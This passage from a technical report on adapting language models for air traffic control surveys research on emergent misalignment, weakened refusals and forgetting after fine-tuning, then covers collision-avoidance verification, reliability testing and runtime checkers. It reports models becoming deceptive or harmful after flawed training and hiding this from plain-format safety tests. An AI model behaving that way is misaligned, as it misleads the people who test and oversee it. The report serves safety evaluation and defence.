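This would explain the spread. A villainous character makes insecure code more probable, so strengthening that character reduces the training loss, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) gives another explanation, which it attributes to earlier research, that a model's weights need to change less for it to become harmful in general than for it to become harmful in one subject only.

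Researchers still dispute how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. A few good examples seemed at first to correct the model's behaviour almost immediately, but most of the improvement came from a difference in answer length.

The broadest comparison so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 flawed datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, on subjects outside the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

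shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A behaviour that rose from 20% to 60% of answers would have a shift of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The two newest models had the smallest shifts, but this may not mean newer models are safer. LoRA reached the attention weights in only 16 of Qwen3.8's 64 layers, so it may have changed that model less.

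Qwen3-8B, which Chang and colleagues adapted to judge readbacks, had a shift of 0.236, and its share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points. Ministral lost almost seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be due to reduced ability.

### Loss of earlier abilities

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of abilities that a model had before fine-tuning. It can occur even when the training data has no flaws. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the target tasks but lowered scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points. In the worst of three nutrition models, also built on Qwen3-8B, the share of non-food queries that the model acknowledged as non-food fell from 99.6% to 10.7%.

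Other studies have found smaller losses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports little to moderate forgetting when developers continued training general models on very large collections of code or mathematics, with less forgetting in larger models. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) concludes from earlier research that developers can't predict the loss from the training method alone, so they have to measure it by testing the model before and after training.

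Wee and colleagues describe an earlier Airbus speech recogniser for air traffic control that was trained further on Chinese-accented speech and then made more errors on accents it had already learned. Van Doorn's ATCOSIM model similarly became worse than unadapted Whisper on every other collection.

*V2TATC* (2026), a study of radio calls and flight paths around San Francisco Bay, used unmodified Whisper instead of a version of Wav2Vec 2.0 fine-tuned on controller speech, partly because Whisper's transcriptions were better. A specialised model therefore isn't automatically the better choice for specialised audio. Forgetting may not be the cause of the weaker transcriptions, since the two speech recognisers differ in design as well as training.

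### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Model makers train their models to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions could weaken those refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, even when the developer didn't intend it.

Two studies from Canada's National Research Council show how hard the effect is to measure. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two general-purpose datasets. Both models complied with more harmful requests after training on either dataset. But the size of the increase varied by chance. With identical data and settings, one model complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending only on the random seed for training.

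Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that fine-tuning can raise or lower the rate of unsafe replies to harmful requests. They used an automated judge to count unsafe replies to 1,840 such requests. Training a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics reduced the rate from 27.0% to 8.5%. Training a one-billion-parameter Llama model on yes/no questions raised it from 9.4% to 17.1%.

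Some of the worst scores were false alarms. After training on multiple-choice science questions, the Qwen model answered many harmful requests with a single letter. The judge rated many of these replies unsafe, although a reply of "C" contains no harmful information. An aviation model trained to give one of three commands could fail a standard safety test for the same reason.

Even studies of the same model and data can reach different conclusions. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA training of Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics. For that model and dataset, Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured only a small rise, from 5.1% to 6.9%.

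The effect also occurs in models that take speech as input. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), the fine-tuned models could still detect harmful requests internally but refused fewer of them.

### How far this matters in air traffic control

The alarming answers in Betley and colleagues' experiment came from training a model on deliberately flawed data and then asking it open-ended questions. A drone model whose software accepts only "accelerate", "hold" or "decelerate" can't give such answers. Correct data also seems far less risky. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on the same prompts with good answers, the average shift was close to zero.

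The readback datasets contain many pilot errors, but these are correctly labelled as errors, so they train a model to recognise a wrong altitude rather than to give one.

Human-written data also seems to cause less misalignment than synthetic data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on web documents about villains and domination did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same documents did. This is somewhat reassuring for teams that use real radio calls, but less so for teams that generate their training examples with another language model.

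Restricting a model to fixed outputs doesn't entirely remove the problem. Betley and colleagues also tested a Qwen model on multiple-choice questions, and the probability of it choosing the harmful options rose steadily as it was trained on insecure code. Those options were recognisably harmful, whereas an output such as "accelerate" can be right in one situation and dangerous in another. None of these experiments tested whether emergent misalignment would affect that kind of choice.

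Systematic errors in expert labels are a more likely danger. Suppose the people labelling instructions always leave out conditions such as "after passing RIVER", and 5% of instructions contain one. A model that copied the labels perfectly would get 5% of instructions wrong, but would still score 100% on a test set labelled by the same people. Random slips do less damage because the model can't learn a consistent rule from them, and they show up as disagreements between labellers.

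Subtle errors in training data may also make a model misaligned, in addition to teaching it wrong answers. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice, which a reviewer is less likely to notice, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

Unusual inputs are the other main concern. Speech models often do badly at unfamiliar airports, as *How Does Pre-trained Wav2Vec 2.0 Perform on Domain Shifted ASR?* (2022) also found, and the drone model was sensitive to the layout of its prompt. A pilot's plain-English report of smoke in the cockpit may be just as unlike the training data, and forgetting could make the adapted model worse than its base model at understanding it.

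Refusals matter mainly for tools that answer free-form questions, such as an assistant for searching procedures. The closest equivalent for a readback checker is recognising when it has no valid answer because the audio is unreadable or the exchange isn't a readback, and the nutrition model lost almost exactly that ability.

### What reduces the effects

Kaczér and colleagues compared ways of preventing emergent misalignment during training. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on flawed code and flawed legal, medical and security advice. The table shows their results averaged over these four datasets. The last column shows results from a separate, harmless task that tested whether the model could still learn something unusual, in this case new meanings for arithmetic symbols.

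| Method | Harmful answers | Incoherent answers | Unusual arithmetic correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.8% | 18.1% | 30.0% |
| Penalty for changing the model's outputs | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| "Evil" direction added during training | 0.8% | 4.1% | 34.9% |
| Prompt that requests bad behaviour during training | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| 5% general data, chosen at random | 2.2% | 18.5% | 28.5% |
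| 5% general data, specially selected | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.1% |

The penalty method adds a term to the training loss:

L = ordinary loss + λ × D(adapted model, original model)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones, so it stopped the model from learning the new arithmetic at all. It did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, so it might not prevent a model from learning radio phraseology.

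The "evil" direction is a pattern of internal activity associated with malicious answers. The developer adds it during training so that the weights don't have to move that way to fit the flawed data, then removes it afterwards. Steering in the opposite direction can increase misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a run in which steering away from the harmful persona raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, apparently because training overcompensated. In Kaczér and colleagues' tests, adding the "evil" direction also interfered with reinforcement learning. A small model that improved from 66% to 91% on school mathematics without steering ended at 66% with weak steering and 38% with strong steering.

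Mixing in selected general data was the best compromise. To choose the examples, Kaczér and colleagues used an aligned model and several deliberately misaligned ones:

score = (misaligned models' average loss − aligned model's loss) / (aligned model's loss + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from distorting the ranking. If an answer has a loss of 0.5 in the aligned model and 1.5 in the misaligned ones, its score is about 2. A misaligned model would be unlikely to give high-scoring answers, so training on them works against the harmful change. The team also removed refusals from the selection, because too many of them made ordinary answers less coherent. With 5% extra data, this method cut harmful answers by about 94% on average.

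However, mixing in ordinary data can hide the problem from a standard test. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the plain questions were harmful, but 22.3% were harmful when the prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembled the insecure code.

Later clean-up training worked better but did not fully remove the harmful behaviour. After training on 10,000 good examples, a GPT-4o model previously trained on insecure code gave almost no harmful answers to the plain questions, but 0.41% of its answers were harmful with the code format. At that rate, a test of 100 answers would have about a 66% chance of finding no harmful ones.

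Filtering bad examples out of the training data addresses the cause, but nobody has established what share of them is safe to leave in. Wang and colleagues saw misalignment once 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. A "toxic persona" feature inside the model was already more active at 5%, when behavioural tests still found no misalignment. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, 5% insecure code was enough to cause harmful answers in the code format.

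Smaller updates mainly help limit forgetting. *HyperRepair* (2026) cites evidence that lower learning rates, which make each training step smaller, can reduce it. *Industrial-Instruction* reports that LoRA usually preserves more general ability than full fine-tuning but learns the target task less well, and Maaz's speech results showed a similar trade-off. A small adapter does not prevent emergent misalignment, though. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment that produced it with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix.

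A lower learning rate may help there too. After training on insecure code, Domingues and colleagues' models gave essentially no harmful answers to Betley's eight questions, while 4% of the answers from Kaczér and colleagues' unprotected model were harmful. Kaczér and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher, but the studies also used different models, so this is only weak evidence.

Protecting refusals can reduce accuracy. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts a finished LoRA correction to keep it closer to the original safety training. The safest SafeLoRA version of the small Llama model trained on science questions gave unsafe replies 6.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for ordinary LoRA, but its accuracy fell from 55.4% to 46.3%. SafeLoRA made a larger Qwen model trained on the same data both less accurate and less safe.

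Developers can sometimes restore a lost ability with little extra training. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026), a model that specialised in mathematical proofs had lost its general ability to use software tools. Training it on 100 examples of tool use in its own field restored much of that general ability. Developers can only make such a repair if they detect the loss in testing.

### Regression tests for an adapted model

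A regression test checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. A team adapting a model for air traffic control should run these tests on both the base model and the exact adapted version it plans to use, and decide beforehand which results would block its release:

- Test the airports, accents and call types that the base model already handled, plus emergencies described in plain English. The Airbus recogniser got worse on accents it had already learned.
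- Count the individual cases that went from right to wrong, as well as the average score. *HyperRepair* warns that gains on some examples can hide losses on others.
- Include silence, unreadable audio and exchanges outside the tool's job, and measure how often the model correctly gives no answer. The nutrition model stopped recognising most questions outside its subject.
- Have controllers who did not label the training data label a fresh test set without seeing the earlier labels. A test that shares the training data's systematic errors can't detect them.
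- Repeat the safety tests in the live prompt format and in formats resembling each source of training data. Dubiński and colleagues' models passed the plain questions and failed when the format changed.
- If the model can write free text, ask it open-ended questions on unrelated subjects and score deception, dangerous advice and other behaviours separately. In Domingues and colleagues' study, insecure code scored zero on the standard questions while discrimination rose.
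- For a free-text tool, measure refusals on at least two sets of harmful requests, and have people read a sample of the replies. For a model with fixed outputs, record every output that the software rejects. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' automated judge mistook single letters for unsafe advice.
- Train several copies with different random seeds, test each one repeatedly, and report the worst result as well as the average. Fraser and colleagues found a nine-point difference between copies that had the same data and settings.
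- Run the whole set again after any change to the base model, training data, prompt or output format. Each of these changes altered the results in at least one of the experiments above.

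## Collision avoidance software and the evidence a rare failure rate requires

Regression tests can show that an adapted model has got worse at something, but not that its dangerous errors are rare enough. For software that could cause a collision, that may mean less than one failure in ten million hours. ACAS X, a family of onboard collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, shows how much evidence engineers collect for such software. Its developers computed its advice in advance, tested it on millions of simulated encounters and published the algorithm as a standard. Researchers have also proved some properties of an experimental neural-network version. No such proof is available for a language model with billions of weights, so other safeguards would have to prevent its mistakes from causing accidents.

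### How ACAS X chooses its advice

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its hand-written rules assume that pilots respond predictably. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, TCAS told one crew to climb, but they followed a controller's instruction to descend. The other crew descended as TCAS instructed, and the aircraft collided.

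ACAS X replaces most of those rules with a table of numbers, as Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) explain in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. The developers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, which consists of possible states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and penalties. Each state specifies the aircraft's relative positions and speeds, and there can be up to 10 million states. The penalty is very large for a near-collision and small for alerting the pilots or reversing earlier advice.

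A method called dynamic programming then fills in the table, starting at the moment of a possible collision and working backwards:

J(s) = minₐ [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)]

J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s, c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. Suppose a near-collision costs 10,000 and an alert costs 1. If flying on carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of a near-collision and climbing carries a 1 in 10,000 risk, the expected costs are 10 for flying on and 2 for climbing, including the alert, so climbing is the best action. If the risk of flying on were only 1 in 20,000, its expected cost would be 0.5, and the system should not issue an alert.

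In the 2012 version, this calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a 300-megabyte table. In flight, the system estimates the current state once a second. Because its sensors are imperfect, it weights several possible states by probability and picks the action with the best average score.

Some results surprised TCAS experts. When two aircraft are at almost the same height, the best action is sometimes to wait a few seconds, because an early alert could send a pilot the wrong way. Other results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. In a simplified version that assumed pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond, the table gave no alerts in the last five seconds because an alert would have come too late to help. The full model allows for a range of response times.

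### Testing in simulation and in flight

The team compared ACAS X with TCAS on four kinds of encounter:

- radar recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert
- random encounters generated by a statistical model of American airspace
- particular procedures, such as approaches to parallel runways, some with pilot or controller errors added
- stress tests that went beyond anything in the radar data

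The statistical model needed a lot of data. An early model of this type used 1,683 encounters from 12 radar sites, and a later one used 427,367 from 134 sites (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008).

With TCAS, the simulated risk of a near-collision was 9.0% of the risk with no system. With ACAS X it was 4.8%, with 40% fewer alerts than TCAS. On parallel approaches, however, ACAS X gave 2,783 more alerts than TCAS, an increase of more than a third, because the optimisation had not modelled those approaches.

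These figures probably overstate ACAS X's performance slightly, because the team adjusted the system over six rounds of testing on the same four kinds of encounter. Also, since every radar recording comes from a TCAS alert, the recordings can't show whether ACAS X would give unnecessary alerts in traffic where TCAS gave none. Later testing was much larger. *ACAS X*, from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, mentions billions of simulated flight hours.

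Flight tests involve far too few encounters to measure a collision rate. They check whether the software works in real equipment, whether the sensors behave as simulated, and whether pilots accept the advice. NASA's Ikhana aircraft flew with ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, in 2014. A test report for the FAA describes three series of flights with ACAS Xr, the helicopter version, each combining planned encounters with a flight near a busy airport.

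### How ACAS X became a standard

RTCA, an American aviation standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, wrote the detailed standards. The FAA issued an order covering ACAS Xa, the airliner version, on 28 February 2020, according to RTCA committee minutes (2020). International provisions became applicable in November 2022 through ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*. These provisions also cover ACAS Xo, which adds modes to prevent unwanted alerts on parallel approaches, the weak point in the 2012 tests.

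The drone standard, RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), is 1,935 pages long and prescribes the algorithm. Its scope statement, reproduced in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, lists hazard analysis, stress testing, and safety and operational validation among the work behind it. Manufacturers therefore start from an algorithm that others have already examined in detail. Developers who fine-tune a model have no such starting point, since even two copies of a model trained on identical data can behave differently.

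Testing continued after standardisation. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025) describes ACAS X as an upgrade still being tested there, and EUROCAE has been drafting a revised drone standard with a target date of June 2026.

### Neural networks in place of the table

The drone version can advise turns, which requires a larger table. The table that Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) compressed in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* held 600 million numbers. It took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers, even after the team had thinned out the original by a factor of 180. Older certified computers have no formal limit, but the team judged that a version under 120 megabytes would be small enough.

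The team trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores for five options: clear of conflict, and a weak or strong turn to either side. With an ordinary squared-error loss, the network kept only 72–74% of the table's turn advice. A loss that penalised changes in the best option more heavily raised this to 90–94%. The network took up only 2.4 megabytes, but it took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer.

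Julian and colleagues therefore divided the job among 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has about 11,000 weights. In 10 million simulated encounters, this made the system slightly faster than the table, but at first less safe.

| Version | Near-collisions per million encounters | Encounters with reversed advice |
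|---|---|---|
| Table | 147 | 2.7% |
| First set of 45 networks | 185 | 4.8% |
| Penalty moved outside the networks | 156 | 4.4% |
| Also trained with in-flight adjustments | 145 | 3.1% |

The table contained a penalty for ending an alert while the aircraft were still heading for each other. The penalty caused sudden jumps in the scores, which small networks reproduce badly. The team removed it from the training data and applied it to the networks' output with a short formula. In the last version, the training also accounted for adjustments that the system makes to the scores in flight.

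The final networks were about as safe as the table. They differed by roughly 21 near-collisions out of nearly 1,500, which could easily be due to chance. The first set of networks had been 25% worse than the table, and the simulations showed this before anyone flew with them.

### What Reluplex proved

Even 10 million encounters can't test every input, because inputs can take any value within a range and a network could give bad advice between two tested points. Formal verification can cover the whole range. Engineers state a property mathematically, and a program searches for any input that violates it. If a complete search finds none, the property holds for every input in the range.

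The difficulty comes from the networks' rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute max(0, x). Each unit is either on and outputs x, or off and outputs zero. If every unit's state is known, the network is a set of linear equations and inequalities, which the standard simplex method can solve. But a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of states.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoided trying most of these combinations. Its program lets some units temporarily break the max(0, x) rule while it looks for a solution, then repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases for a unit only when that unit has needed repair five times. After each split it recalculates the possible range of the other units, which often settles their states too. The team found that splitting about 10% of the units often settled all the rest.

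They tested 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights. The table shows six of the ten properties.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the "clear" score stays within a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| If the other aircraft is close ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 hours |
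| If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| If it is far enough away, the advice is "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | Not reported |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is "clear" or the same turn | 1 | Found a violation | 11 hours |

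The violation confirmed that the network disagreed with the original table, as simulation had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain it. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the team later decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable and the property was too strict. Writing the right property can be hard even for a system with only five numerical inputs.

The proofs are also narrower than their descriptions suggest. "Close ahead and approaching" means that the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and approaching almost head-on, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more, so the proof doesn't apply at 1,400 feet. None of the properties establishes that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, which also depends on the sensors, the pilot and later advice. Katz and colleagues add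 that their program used rounded arithmetic, so its results were not strictly guaranteed.

### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

Verification has become much faster. The original ACAS Xu problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 round of this annual competition gave each verification tool 116 seconds per problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on a network's outputs using graphics processors and splits the problem only where the bounds are too loose.

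The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million weights. The properties to be verified for it covered small changes to particular images, affecting anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values. One set of problems used two much smaller transformers, the type of network used in language models. Both classified images, had two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 weights, and included a simplification that made them easier to verify.

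Verification tools can have bugs. The competition's organisers deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and gave 10 for a right one, and one set of problems contained hidden violations to catch tools that wrongly reported a proof. The field is still active. The 2026 competition took place in Lisbon (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are often used for images.

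### Why a language model is harder to verify

A language model with eight billion weights is about 600,000 times the size of one ACAS Xu network and 58 times the size of the competition's image classifier. In the worst case, the verification work grows exponentially with the number of units that can switch on or off. Language models also contain operations that are harder to bound than max(0, x), and they generate an answer one token at a time, with each token affecting the next.

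It is also hard to state what the model should do, and faster computers would not help with that. An engineer can describe a region of airspace with a few inequalities, but no one has a formula for every way a pilot might report low fuel, or for every safe reply. An engineer could prove that a model's answer stays the same when certain words change, but the proof would be useful only if the answer was right.

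Restricting the input can make the problem manageable. The drone model described earlier received its information in a fixed format and chose one of three actions. Suppose the designers rounded speeds to whole metres per second from 0 to 45, used five distance labels and described two neighbouring drones. This would allow 46³ × 5², or about 2.4 million, possible prompts. At 0.2 seconds each, one computer could try them all in under six days. If the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, this would check every individual decision, but it wouldn't show that a series of those decisions keeps the drones apart.

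Another option is to verify a small network that works alongside the language model. One of the 2025 benchmarks uses networks with about 4,000 weights to classify sentences, for instance to detect when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A larger model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verification tool then tries to prove that the small network gives the right label at every point in a box containing the original sentence and several rewordings. Kaulen and colleagues mention that verified networks could screen inputs to larger systems. But the proof doesn't cover the larger model that produces the numbers, and a new wording may fall outside the box.

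### How much testing a low failure rate needs

Without a proof, the most direct evidence is a long test with no failures. If each trial has an independent probability p of failure, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this equal to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n for large n

Ten trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 26%, and a thousand show that it is below about 0.3%. The same rule applies to hours of operation. The Bluebird agent Hawk had no recorded loss of separation in its three half-hour exam runs, but even if the traffic were representative, those 1.5 hours would show only that the rate was below about two per hour.

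| Failure rate to be shown, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one system running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A single failure during the test raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the test must be more than half as long again to support the same claim. If the developers correct the fault and retrain the model, they have a different model and, strictly, need to restart the test.

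Accident rates in air traffic management are near the bottom of this table. By 2007, jet airliners had about one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour (Kuchar and Drumm, *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, 2007). Official targets are similar. ICAO's target for collisions due to a loss of vertical separation is 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, and a Eurocontrol safety requirement capped accidents with a direct contribution from air traffic management at 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. These figures cover the whole system, so any one piece of software can account for only part of the allowed risk.

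Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that ordinary testing can't demonstrate such low failure rates. They calculated that if software had a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. Predicting reliability from the rate at which programmers find bugs doesn't help much. Extending the trend from one experiment, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years.

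In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly argue that the requirements for the most critical software are often at or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate. But in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, and that developers who simply follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli also describe an exception, calculating that a program receiving one input a day could be tested in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second.

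Simulation can also run faster than real time. If a language model made one decision every five seconds and each decision took 0.2 seconds to compute, 30 million simulated hours would take 1,000 processors about 50 days. That would be expensive but possible. However, the result would apply only to the simulated world. If real controllers meet a dangerous kind of radio fault once in a million hours and the simulator leaves it out, more simulated hours won't reveal it.

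### Simulating rare events more often

Testers can save time by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and correcting for this afterwards. Kochenderfer and colleagues added pilot errors to some ACAS X simulations because collecting enough real examples would have taken decades. The correction gives each run a weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ wᵢfᵢ

Here fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the real probability of that run's conditions divided by their probability in the simulator.

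Suppose a blocked radio affects one real run in 10,000, and testers simulate it in half of 10,000 runs. Each blocked run has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If 25 of them end in a loss of separation and no other runs do, the estimated failure rate is 25 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ per run. Ordinary simulation would take about two million runs to produce one such failure.

The estimate is less precise than it looks because it depends on the other 5,000 runs, which had a working radio and no failures. By the 3/n rule, those runs show only that the failure rate in normal conditions is below 6 × 10⁻⁴, a limit 1,200 times the estimate. The method therefore works well only when testers already know which conditions cause nearly all the failures.

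It is reasonable to test collision avoidance software only on dangerous encounters, because it matters only when aircraft are close together. If such encounters occur once in 100,000 hours, a target of 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour allows one encounter in 100 to end in a collision, and 300 representative encounters without a collision would be enough to show that the software meets the target. But a language model acting as the controller could turn two aircraft that were safely apart towards each other. An unusual callsign or a change in the prompt might cause this error, so testers can't limit themselves to encounters that already look dangerous.

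### When two safety layers fail together

Engineers can also divide the job among several layers of protection. If a model makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 calls and a second program misses one error in 1,000, engineers can multiply the rates and expect one undetected error in a million calls only if the second program is no more likely to fail when the first one has.

Suppose the model and the checking program rely on the same automatic transcript, and 1% of calls are very noisy. Suppose also that each fails on 9% of noisy calls and 0.01% of clear ones.

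- Each layer's overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.09 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.001.
- Multiplying the overall rates gives 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 joint failure per million calls.
- Taking the noise into account gives 0.01 × 0.09² + 0.99 × 0.0001², or about 81 per million.

The last figure still assumes that the layers fail independently within the noisy calls. If the same misheard digit always made both fail, they would fail together on at least 0.01 × 0.09 of all calls, or 900 per million, and the second layer would be almost useless. At 81 joint failures per million, a test of 1,000 calls would have a 92% chance of finding none.

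Separately written programs share weaknesses too. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Language models fine-tuned from the same base model, or on the same labels, have even more in common.

Onboard collision avoidance is a more independent layer because it uses its own surveillance and doesn't rely on the controller, but it deserves only limited credit. The European ACAS Xa standard, in an extract on GlobalSpec, cites studies in which such systems reduced the risk of mid-air collision by at least a factor of three. If designers relied on only that factor, a target of 10⁻⁸ would still require everything else to achieve 3 × 10⁻⁸. One layer can also undermine another, as the controller's instruction undermined collision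 avoidance at Überlingen. A human controller who checks the model's output may be misled by the same noisy radio call that misled the model.

### A simple program that limits the model

Designers can instead assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and put a much simpler program between it and the aircraft. The program checks each proposed action and replaces any it can't show to be safe. Engineers then have to verify the simple program and its replacement action, which is far easier than verifying the model.

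Take a drone that is catching up with a slower one ahead. The checking program allows "accelerate" only if the gap is at least

d + vt + v²/(2b)

where d is the minimum separation, v is the closing speed after accelerating, t is the time until the next check and b is the braking rate. With a minimum separation of 50 metres, a closing speed of 20 metres per second, one second between checks and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the required gap is 50 + 20 + 50 = 120 metres. If the gap is smaller, the program orders the drone to slow down.

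The gap can't fall below 50 metres, whatever the language model writes, if the drone starts with enough room, the same check covers every action, and the drone ahead keeps its speed. The proof also assumes accurate positions and working brakes, so engineers have to test those. If routes merged, the program would also have to consider drones behind and to the side. Airliners can't stop in the air, so their fallback might be an unoccupied level. The program would then have to confirm before each instruction that the level was still available.

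A simple checker can justify multiplying probabilities in another way, because whether it contains a fault is settled before it is used and doesn't depend on the noise on a particular call. If the model fails once in 1,000 hours and engineers can justify 99% confidence that the checker is free of faults, the expected rate of undetected failures is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. "Free of faults" has to include the checker's requirements and inputs. Multiplying the two numbers isn't justified if both rest on the same mistaken assumption.

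The fine-tuned drone model still averaged at least one near-collision per run, so a checker would probably have to overrule it often, and the frequent braking would delay deliveries. A checker works best where a short calculation can identify a dangerous output, such as a turn that brings two aircraft too close. It is less suited to checking transcripts of radio calls, because no such calculation can determine whether a pilot said "seven zero" or "nine zero".

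## The European aviation regulator's proposed approval process

A provider that wanted to use a fine-tuned model in European air traffic control, even with a simple program checking its output, would need a regulator to accept its evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which drafts the EU's aviation safety rules, has been working since 2020 on what to require of systems that contain AI. As of September 2026, it had still produced only guidance papers and draft rules, none of them binding.

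An applicant seeking approval for a fine-tuned readback checker could follow most of the proposed steps. The hardest part would be the base model, because EASA's approach depends on knowing what data a model was trained on, and the makers of large models rarely publish their training data.

### Guidance and draft rules

EASA's latest finished guidance is *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, also called Concept Paper Issue 02. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive or detailed guidance. The table shows the status of each document in September 2026.

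| Document | Date | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | March 2024 | Finished guidance, not binding |
| First draft rules (NPA 2025-07) | November 2025 | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA had not yet published its responses |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft guidance; comments closed on 12 August |
| Second draft rules | Promised for 2026 | Not yet published |

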